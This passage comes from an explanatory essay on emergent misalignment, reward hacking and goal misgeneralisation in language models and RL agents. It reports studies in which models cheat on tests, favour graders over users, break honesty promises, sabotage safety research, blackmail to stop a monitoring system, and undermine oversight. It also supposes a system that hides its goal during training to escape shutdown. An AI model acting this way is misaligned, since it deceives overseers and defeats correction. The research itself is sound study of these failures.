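A change can therefore affect many subjects and still appear mainly with one kind of prompt. Someone who tested these models only with ordinary questions would think they were nearly harmless.

Replications have given very different rates of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models, including one pretrained with extra material on alignment, became misaligned on each of three datasets. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

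The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions asked. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. After training on insecure code, the models' average rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight main questions was zero. On a larger test, however, their rate of discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the gap between its starting value and 100%. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed on any dataset, possibly because the training method could alter only part of its unusual architecture. Misalignment does spread beyond the training task, but the amount varies too much between tests and models for a single rate to describe it.

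### Is there a shared cause?

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made similar datasets of wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of them, but not after training on correct versions. A model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the model. This is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 whose activity had risen, and tested these by steering, much as with persona vectors. Ten features had the strongest effects. Adding one of them to the original GPT-4o's activity made it misaligned, and subtracting it made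 the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others are associated with sarcasm.

One explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to write as many kinds of character, including some who would give bad car advice. When the model is fine-tuned on such advice, strengthening one of these characters helps it match the data. The same character would also approve of robbing banks, so the model becomes more likely to express that view too. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers gave similar results. A score carries far less information than a written answer, which suggests that the training drew on something the model already had.

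Two other papers support this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found such features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, so they can't simply be a by-product of it.

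*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) gives a different explanation. The misaligned model and the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, assigned similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, so fine-tuning may weaken the assistant's restraint without teaching it anything new. This is probably part of what happens, but it doesn't fit one of Wang and colleagues' experiments very well. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became broadly misaligned only after training on bad advice.

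Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's representation. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to act as an evil character did not show this pattern.

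They also compared the directions in which training on different datasets had shifted a model's activity. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with an average of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This counts against the idea that a single mechanism controls bad behaviour, but not against the idea that a model has several personas that different data can strengthen. Wang and colleagues likewise found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of misbehaviour.

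### Why a narrow change is harder to make

An engineer might want a model that gives bad medical advice but is otherwise unchanged, perhaps to test whether an auditor can catch it. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue that a general change is easier to learn than this narrow one, and more stable. Hao and Andrews summarise the finding in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026), writing that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss (the error that training tries to reduce).

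A simplified example shows how training could come to favour the general change. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, g and n, which both start at zero. Raising g makes bad answers more likely on every subject, while raising n does so only in medicine. The tendency to give bad medical advice is

z = 3g + n,

so g has three times the effect of n. Ordinary training changes each number in proportion to its effect, so g also rises three times as fast. By the time z reaches 10, g is 3 and n is 1. Outside medicine n does nothing, but the tendency to answer badly is still 3g, or 9.

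A narrow solution, with g at 0 and n at 10, makes the medical advice just as bad and changes nothing else. But its distance from the starting values is 10, compared with √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, for the general solution.

According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Soligo and colleagues avoided the broad change by adding a KL divergence penalty, like the one that kept OpenAI's cheerful text close to the original model's. In the simplified example, applying such a penalty to questions outside medicine would keep g near zero, so the change in medical answers would have to come from n.

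Others have looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules, but none produced a strong run that behaved better elsewhere with a similar or lower loss. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) had more success by changing the rank of the fine-tuning, which sets how many directions the weight changes can take. In a model with 32 billion weights, a higher rank made insecure code more common and broad misalignment rarer. One interpretation is that low-rank training is too constrained to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses an existing persona that happens to produce some. Smaller models didn't show the same pattern.

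Stopping training early can also help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so engineers can often stop in time. Where that meant losing some task performance, stopping 75% to 87% of the way through the task still gave an aligned model. The delay before misalignment doesn't fit the simplified example, in which g and n rise together, unless misbehaviour elsewhere becomes visible only after g passes some threshold.

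*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four ways to prevent broad misbehaviour while still allowing the narrow kind. The best one added general examples to the training data, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predict them. However, the models in the table above had also learned from mixed data, and they still misbehaved when the prompt looked like code. An engineer who wants a narrow change apparently has to specify what should stay the same, then test whether it does in contexts that resemble the training data.

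### Cheating on programming tests

The spread can start with reward hacking as well as with examples of bad advice. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a program can exit before its tests can fail.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that made cheating possible. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. When the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the misbehaviour did not spread. As with the requested insecure code, the same conduct had different side effects when the prompt gave it an innocent explanation.

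Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama 3.3 and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Some of the tests for misalignment gave models a chance to blackmail someone to prevent the introduction of a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misalignment rose as cheating did, but with the reframing prompt it stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

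Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's opinion of cheating in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking even when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning, it was more misaligned than cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. Misalignment scores for individual training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. The documents had changed what the model said about cheating, but cheating was still connected to other bad behaviour, and Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened this connection. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then expressed those views,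 so it seems easier to create a new connection than to remove an old one.

Reframing doesn't always work, either. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it in an earlier replication. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that told it to answer wrongly. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if the model had learned from its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. The reframing may have tied the misbehaviour to the prompt instead of preventing it.

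The change may also spread less widely than in Anthropic's study. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but scored 0% on their main test of misalignment.

### Can the models still recognise harm?

A model that recommends a dangerous treatment may still be able to recognise that the treatment is dangerous. Its classifier has changed only if it has lost that ability.

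Models often keep their general ability. Domingues and colleagues tested their models on science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions. Averaged over the 13 datasets, six of the eight models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their starting values. The most misaligned model lost 6.7 points, so part of its apparent misalignment may be due to lost ability. But a model could do well at arithmetic and still be unable to recognise bad medical advice.

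Tests of truthfulness come closer, but they are hard to interpret. Dubiński and colleagues report that Betley's misaligned models scored only 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model can score low either because it no longer has the facts or because it has them and still picks the wrong answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained another model on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and all other dishes were safe. It did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA and gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A model can evidently learn some harmful behaviour without losing its general grasp of the facts, though the researchers didn't give it the truthfulness test with fish in the prompt.

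Misaligned models can also recover quickly. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with 35 steps of training on secure code, using four examples per step. The model had probably never lost its knowledge of what harms people, since so few programming examples could hardly have retaught it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because a similarly fast recovery in its experiments came largely from a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models repeatedly became misaligned.

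The best direct evidence that recognition can survive a change of goal comes from work on refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in models' activity for whether an instruction is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of harm. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had "minimal impact" on the internal signal for harmfulness, so their behaviour changed while their recognition of harm mostly stayed the same, as the replacement claim requires. But a model that stops refusing hasn't necessarily acquired the goal of doing harm.

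Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, studied models that gave harmful answers without being asked to. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. Then they showed each resulting model a harmful answer and a harmless one, one of which was its own, and asked which it would be more likely to give.

The model trained on risky financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code chose its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time but its own harmless answers 97% of the time, so it usually chose the harmless answer whether or not that answer was its own. To favour one kind of answer this consistently, a model has to be able to tell the two kinds apart. These two models may be making much the same distinction and using it in opposite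 ways, like the agents that seek and avoid smiles. However, the answers in each pair were easy to tell apart, because another model had written the alternatives to be clearly opposite, and a blunt tone could have made the harmful ones recognisable.

A model's self-description is weaker evidence of what it can recognise, because a model may misdescribe itself and still classify other people's answers correctly. When Weckauff and colleagues asked the models whether they resembled a well-behaved AI or a harmful one, the models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the harmful one at least 96% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the well-behaved one, although each had answered most of the test questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That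 Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after misaligned training and less harmful after corrective training, though some smaller versions kept behaving badly after their self-ratings improved.

Weckauff and colleagues asked their models to rate the harmfulness of one another's answers from 1 to 5. All six rated harmless answers too high and harmful ones too low. This could mean that fine-tuning had damaged their judgement, but a rater who gave every answer a 3 would make the same errors. The comparison doesn't include the original Qwen model, which might have made the same errors before any fine-tuning.

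### The missing test

Researchers have rarely given a model the same test of harm recognition before and after it becomes broadly misaligned. In such a test, the original model, the misaligned model and a control trained on good advice in the same format could all rate answers that several people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Some of the answers would be on the subject of the fine-tuning and some on other subjects.

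The simplest way to score the ratings is to measure how often a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher harm rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. For simplicity, suppose a model gives all harmful answers the same rating and all harmless answers a different one.

| Model after fine-tuning | Rating of harmful answers | Rating of harmless answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
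| Rates as before | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Has become more lenient | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No longer tells them apart | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Tells them apart but reverses its ratings | 1 | 5 | 0 |

A score near 0.5 would show that the ratings no longer reflect the distinction, but a score near 0 would show that the model still makes it. The lenient model also still makes the distinction, although it might pass answers it would once have flagged.

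A misaligned model might hide what it recognises by answering at random. The testers should also ask it to predict how a panel of doctors would rate each answer. They should then train a probe on the original model's activity and check whether the probe still works on the fine-tuned model. They should repeat all the tests with prompts that resemble the training data, because misbehaviour tends to remain on those prompts after mixed training.

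*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a related experiment. Researchers would train a model on harmful data while also training it to play other characters and answer questionnaires as them the way it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while those characters stayed as distinct as before, this would show that the assistant's character can change without damaging the model's ability to tell characters apart.

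## Can training determine which recognised category becomes the goal?

Fine-tuning can change what a model pursues, often more widely than its trainers intended. Designers also have the earlier problem of instilling the goal they want, as with the network that could collect full reward by heading for either smiles or lamps. Training it for ten times as long in the same buildings wouldn't help, because seeking lamps would still earn as much reward as seeking smiles.

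The reward in this example is correct, since it goes to the right room every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, somebody gives the model a goal that only approximates what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns the wrong general lesson from its training and competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The standard example of goal misgeneralisation is an experiment with a coin.

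### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in a random place that the agent could reach.

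The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. It got many coins only because they lay on its way, so its success rate doesn't show how often it ignored them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

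Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Placing it randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further.

Two per cent isn't a general rule, however. In a maze version of the experiment, the researchers trained mice to find cheese placed at random within a region in the top right corner. The mice kept heading for the corner instead of the cheese until the region was quite large, probably because going to the corner still took them close to the cheese.

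It isn't clear that the CoinRun agent recognised coins but ignored them. Its network had an actor, which picked the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but they didn't discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Perhaps the network had never learned a usable category for coins, since it didn't need one.

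A single reward had also led the actor and the critic to learn different substitutes for the coin. The actor favoured moving right, while the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just to the left of the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, an agent following the critic should have stopped there, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

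### Capabilities and goals

Distinguishing a wrong goal from incompetence requires a test for each. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a model as capable of a task in some setting if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to do it well there. The tuning can be a better prompt or a small amount of further training. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal.

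One of their examples is an agent in a simulated world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, the agent was often accompanied by a bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that visited them in a wrong order. The agent kept following despite the penalties, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It received its past rewards as input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

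When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost capability and got stuck near the top of the map. A stuck agent gets roughly no reward, which is better than the damage an agent can do by skilfully following the wrong guide.

These definitions are about behaviour and don't require the model to represent a goal internally. They are also stricter than the one Langosco and colleagues use, which doesn't require the agent to be capable of the intended task. To judge whether an agent is goal-directed, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely its path would be if the agent were heading for some goal with how likely the same path would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly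 becomes impractical in larger worlds.

### Why the skill survives

Every CoinRun training level rewarded jumping over obstacles, whichever goal the agent was acquiring. But no level rewarded pursuing the coin more than pursuing the right-hand end, so the training did not favour the coin as the goal.

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach skills that work in new environments, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They expect networks to pick up proxies that are easier to learn or more common than the goal itself. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

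An agent could score poorly in a new setting because it lacks skill rather than because it has the wrong goal, so experimenters need to check which. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well its agents do at the proxy goal, which the training never rewards. The agents that failed at the intended goal could still pursue the proxy. The paper proposes training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These should include the rare levels where the goal and the proxy require different behaviour.

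These experiments support the idea that skills and goals are separable. Much the same running and jumping can serve the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of going right, and a small change in the levels affects which goal the agent learns. But the experiments are also evidence against the simple form of the training claim, because the researchers wrote the correct reward and still got a goal they hadn't chosen. The results don't establish how often this happens by accident, and Shah and colleagues point out that they constructed many of their examples deliberately.

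### Right reasoning, wrong answer

The coin and sphere experiments were early work with small agents, but Shah and colleagues also tested one language model, Gopher. They gave it ten example conversations in which it had to ask a user for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, its output was "What's 6?"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a closer counterpart of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning and then choose an option. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training and could be in any position in the other. The reward depended on the choice and the format, not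 on the quality of the reasoning.

The researchers tested both groups on 135 new questions with the correct answers in mixed positions. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights got about 67% right after the mixed training. After the training in which A was always correct, it got about 26% right, close to chance, and chose A about 99% of the time.

Unlike the CoinRun agent, these models wrote down some of what they had worked out. Another language model judged how often their reasoning supported the correct answer but they chose a wrong one, usually A.

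| Model | After training with mixed positions | After training with A always correct | After 200 further steps with mixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, found fewer of these cases. For the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the rate was 19%, compared with 66% from the judge. But the check found almost none in the models trained with mixed positions, so the biased training caused the split between reasoning and answer. In one answer, the model explicitly rejected A in its reasoning and then chose A.

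This is better evidence than CoinRun that a system can identify the right target and still choose another. In both cases, training rewarded two policies equally and the system learned the one its designers didn't want. But the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward, so the outcome also depended on what the model could already do and how it learned. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model with 8 billion weights was badly affected.

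The habit also spread to other questions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The smaller Qwen model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. A tester who used only the first arrangement might have mistaken the model's preference for the letter A for a preference for harmful options.

Further training with mixed positions repaired some models but not others. Two of the three trained copies of the smaller Qwen model still chose A for about 84% of questions on a 50-question test of school and college subjects other than mathematics. These copies had learned to prefer A during mathematics training, and further mathematics training didn't remove that preference in the other subjects.

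### What reward can select

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, is a way of thinking about all these cases. It treats training as a process that strengthens whatever motivations lead to high-scoring behaviour. If several motivations would produce the same behaviour in training, something other than that behaviour determines which one the system ends up with.

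Suppose a network starts with two motives, seeking lamps and seeking smiles, and the lamp motive has ten times as much influence because lamps are easier to see. Each time following a motive would have earned the reward, training multiplies that motive's influence by 1.1. If the brightest lamp is always in the room with the most smiles, both motives grow at the same rate, and the lamp motive stays ten times as strong however long training lasts.

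Suppose the designers move the lamp to the wrong room in 2% of the training buildings. Over 1,000 buildings, the lamp motive misses 20 rewards, so its advantage shrinks by a factor of 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and it is still slightly stronger than the smile motive. Over 5,000 buildings, it misses 100 rewards and its advantage shrinks by a factor of about 13,800, which leaves the smile motive more than 1,000 times as strong. A small share of varied examples can therefore determine which motive ends up stronger if training continues long enough, as the moved coins seem to have done in CoinRun.

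Real networks don't contain a list of separate motives, and training adjusts many weights at once. Training may also change a network very little once it already collects nearly all the reward. The arithmetic still helps to show that designers can eliminate a rival to the intended goal only by finding situations in which the rival scores worse.

There may be no such situation for some rivals. Suppose the network also has a motive to do whatever the grader (the automatic process that scores its behaviour) will score highly. This motive earns the reward wherever the lamp is, so moving the lamp never weakens it. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, such as rewarding a room full of cardboard faces, only the grader motive earns those rewards. By the same arithmetic, a grader that is wrong 2% of the time could make the grader motive much stronger than the smile motive.

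Shah and colleagues describe an even more troublesome alternative. A very knowledgeable system might have some unrelated goal and know that its designers would shut it down if it behaved badly. It would behave exactly as the intended system does throughout training. The training scores therefore couldn't rule out such a system, but they also wouldn't be evidence that one exists.

### Does a model care about the task or the grader?

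Researchers can still tell some of these motives apart by changing what a model believes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were doing what people intended or what they thought a grader would reward. These motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite contents. In one set, for example, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy followed the preference its documents gave for the grader, the model was probably doing what it thought the grader would reward.

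A simpler version of the test, in which the documents described only one party's preferences, had failed because the models tended to assume that other parties shared them. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leaders would agree, and adopted it. Describing conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. The researchers then tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model served.

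They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest but could complete the job only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when they said it rewards honesty |
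|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on the grader's supposed preferences. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 programming tests, though unevenly. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b became more than twice as responsive to the grader's supposed preferences after other researchers trained it to cheat on tests.

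The measurements come from unfinished versions of one model, mostly on programming tasks, where clues about grading are common. They are what one would expect if training strengthens any motive that leads to high scores, but they don't establish that a released model cares only about its grader. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the usual remedy, adding varied situations, may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts its grader will score well in the new situations too.

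### Predicting which goal will win

If the reward is consistent with several goals, designers will find it hard to predict which one a network will acquire. In a maze experiment from the coin study, for example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

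Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with agents usually generalising by shape more than by colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some on one object and others on two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for each of 276 pairs. The cross influenced the agents more than any other feature. Which feature a network favours evidently depends on details such as how the pictures look and how the network processes them.

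The agents' preferences were fairly orderly, although nothing in the training required this. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent. They then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in pairs they had held back, and were right for about 90% of those pairs.

The order of training also mattered. An agent that had first learned to seek one object often kept some preference for its features after training on another, even if those features were no longer rewarded. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new features. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings can keep seeking red and never learn much about rings. This is a problem for designers who hope to correct a goal with later training.

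Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it worked on kinds of training that they hadn't used to fit it. If something similar worked for language models, designers could choose a training sequence based on the goal it was likely to produce. Nobody knows whether it would, since these agents navigated mazes eight squares wide.

Another possibility is to interfere with the learning itself. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, a method from 2025, removes a chosen concept from a model's internal activity during fine-tuning so the model can't learn to rely on it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a gentler method, which finds the unwanted concept without labels and blocks only the weight changes that would tie the model's behaviour to it, so the model can still represent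 the concept. In the smiles and lamps example, this would mean letting the network recognise lamps but preventing it from learning to head for them. That is close to keeping a classifier and choosing the goal separately.

### Does selection tie goals to intelligence?

Training, like evolution, keeps what performs well. Some critics of the orthogonality thesis argue that such processes select knowledge and goals together, so the two aren't independent in any system people are likely to build.

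Heylighen bases his version on biology. An animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Here, recognising the danger and avoiding it evolved for the same purpose. Vision likewise picks out threats and opportunities and largely ignores neutral background, so what an animal perceives already reflects what it needs. He sees a similar link in language models. To continue a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is", a model has to learn that people usually write a condemnation next.

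Other critics, writing in 2026, argue that an agent can only have goals that its world model can represent. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't want a job because it has no concept of one. They add that selection also shapes the world model, favouring concepts that let the agent represent useful goals. On this view, someone who understood the selection process well enough could narrow down the goals an AI system was likely to have.

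The most ambitious argument is about where selection leads in the long run. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep working out what "paperclip" means as its understanding of physics improves. A rival that values intelligence and power for their own sake doesn't have to do this work, so it should win a long competition. Supporters of this argument don't expect the winner to be kind to humans. They also accept that a paperclip maximiser could exist and might gain control early enough to end the competition. But they think it would need more and more intelligence to keep control, so the selection pressure would continue.

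The possibility claim is about which agents could exist, so these arguments about which agents are likely don't refute it. Supporters of the arguments mostly accept this distinction. The worm isn't a counterexample either, because the claim covers only goals about categories the agent recognises.

In evolution too, one category can serve several goals. Some people drink coffee because it tastes bitter. A wolf, a sheepdog and a guard dog all recognise sheep, but the wolf eats them, the sheepdog herds them and the guard dog protects them. Breeders produced the two kinds of dog by selecting for different behaviour, so selection can connect the same category to different goals.

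An agent that seeks smiles and one that prevents them both have to work out what a smile is when their understanding of faces changes, so the effort of reinterpreting a goal doesn't favour it over its opposite. A paperclip maximiser can also pursue intelligence as a means, as most supporters of orthogonality expect it to. Nobody has measured whether valuing intelligence for its own sake would give a rival a decisive advantage.

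Selection arguments are stronger against the training claim. If training favours some goals over others, designers can't expect to install every goal with equal ease. The experiments with coins and coloured shapes support this, but they don't support a general drift towards valuing intelligence, because the networks picked up preferences for moving right, for crosses and for the letter A.

Heylighen also seems right about where language models start. A model that has learned from human writing is unlikely to propose making paperclips out of people. But emergent misalignment shows that the values a model absorbs along with its knowledge may not continue to determine what it does.

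### Pointing a trained search at a new target

If reward can't reliably single out a goal, engineers might be able to set one after training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes pointing the network's search for plans at the concept the engineers want. They could then choose directly between smiles and lamps, even if the two had always appeared together in training, provided the network represented them separately.

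Wentworth's proposal assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learning systems tend to arrive at similar concepts because of how the world is structured. If it holds, a capable system should have a concept for something like human values or what its user intends. The proposal also assumes that training can produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, as *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) argued. Wentworth needs this search to be general enough to work with a different objective.

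Evidence is growing that models have usable internal concepts, at least for some targets. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found a separate direction for harmfulness. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic used probes on its model Claude Fable 5 and found that it represented tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from tasks that are hard to cheat on. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A concept of what the user really wants would be more useful but harder to check. A powerful search aimed at any such concept would also tend to find its false positives, as the agent with a thousand rooms did.

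Evidence for a general search process is weaker. *Searching for Goals* tested Wentworth's idea on the small Craftax network and concluded that the network had reflexes that could be at least partly redirected, but no long-range planning that could be. Such a network might move towards a nearby cow or tree, depending on its goal, without working out the steps to anything far away. Researchers could redirect the mouse in the maze network, but perhaps only by giving it a false belief about where the cheese was. MuZero does have a search process, which its designers wrote, but the search depends heavily on what the network learned for its old goal.

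Sen Sharma and colleagues came closer to what Wentworth wants when they switched a language model to the next step of a different programming task. But the model was following a written list, so the experiment doesn't show that it had a general planner.

Some people in the discussion of Wentworth's proposal pointed out that anyone can already redirect a language model by changing the prompt. This works well for everyday tasks, and if it kept working in far more capable systems, much of the problem would disappear. However, it depends on the model already being disposed to do what the prompt asks. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, while other text in the input indicated that a grader would reward an even one. The model ignored the user's request and gave the answer the grader would reward. To change its preference for satisfying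 the grader, engineers would have to alter something deeper than the prompt.

Critics also object that the proposal is of little use until interpretability tools are very good. An overseer can act on a tool that shows only that a model is representing dangerous germs while it answers a question about gardening. But an engineer who wants to retarget the model's search has to find both the search and the right concept, and be confident that no other part of the network is still pursuing the old goal.
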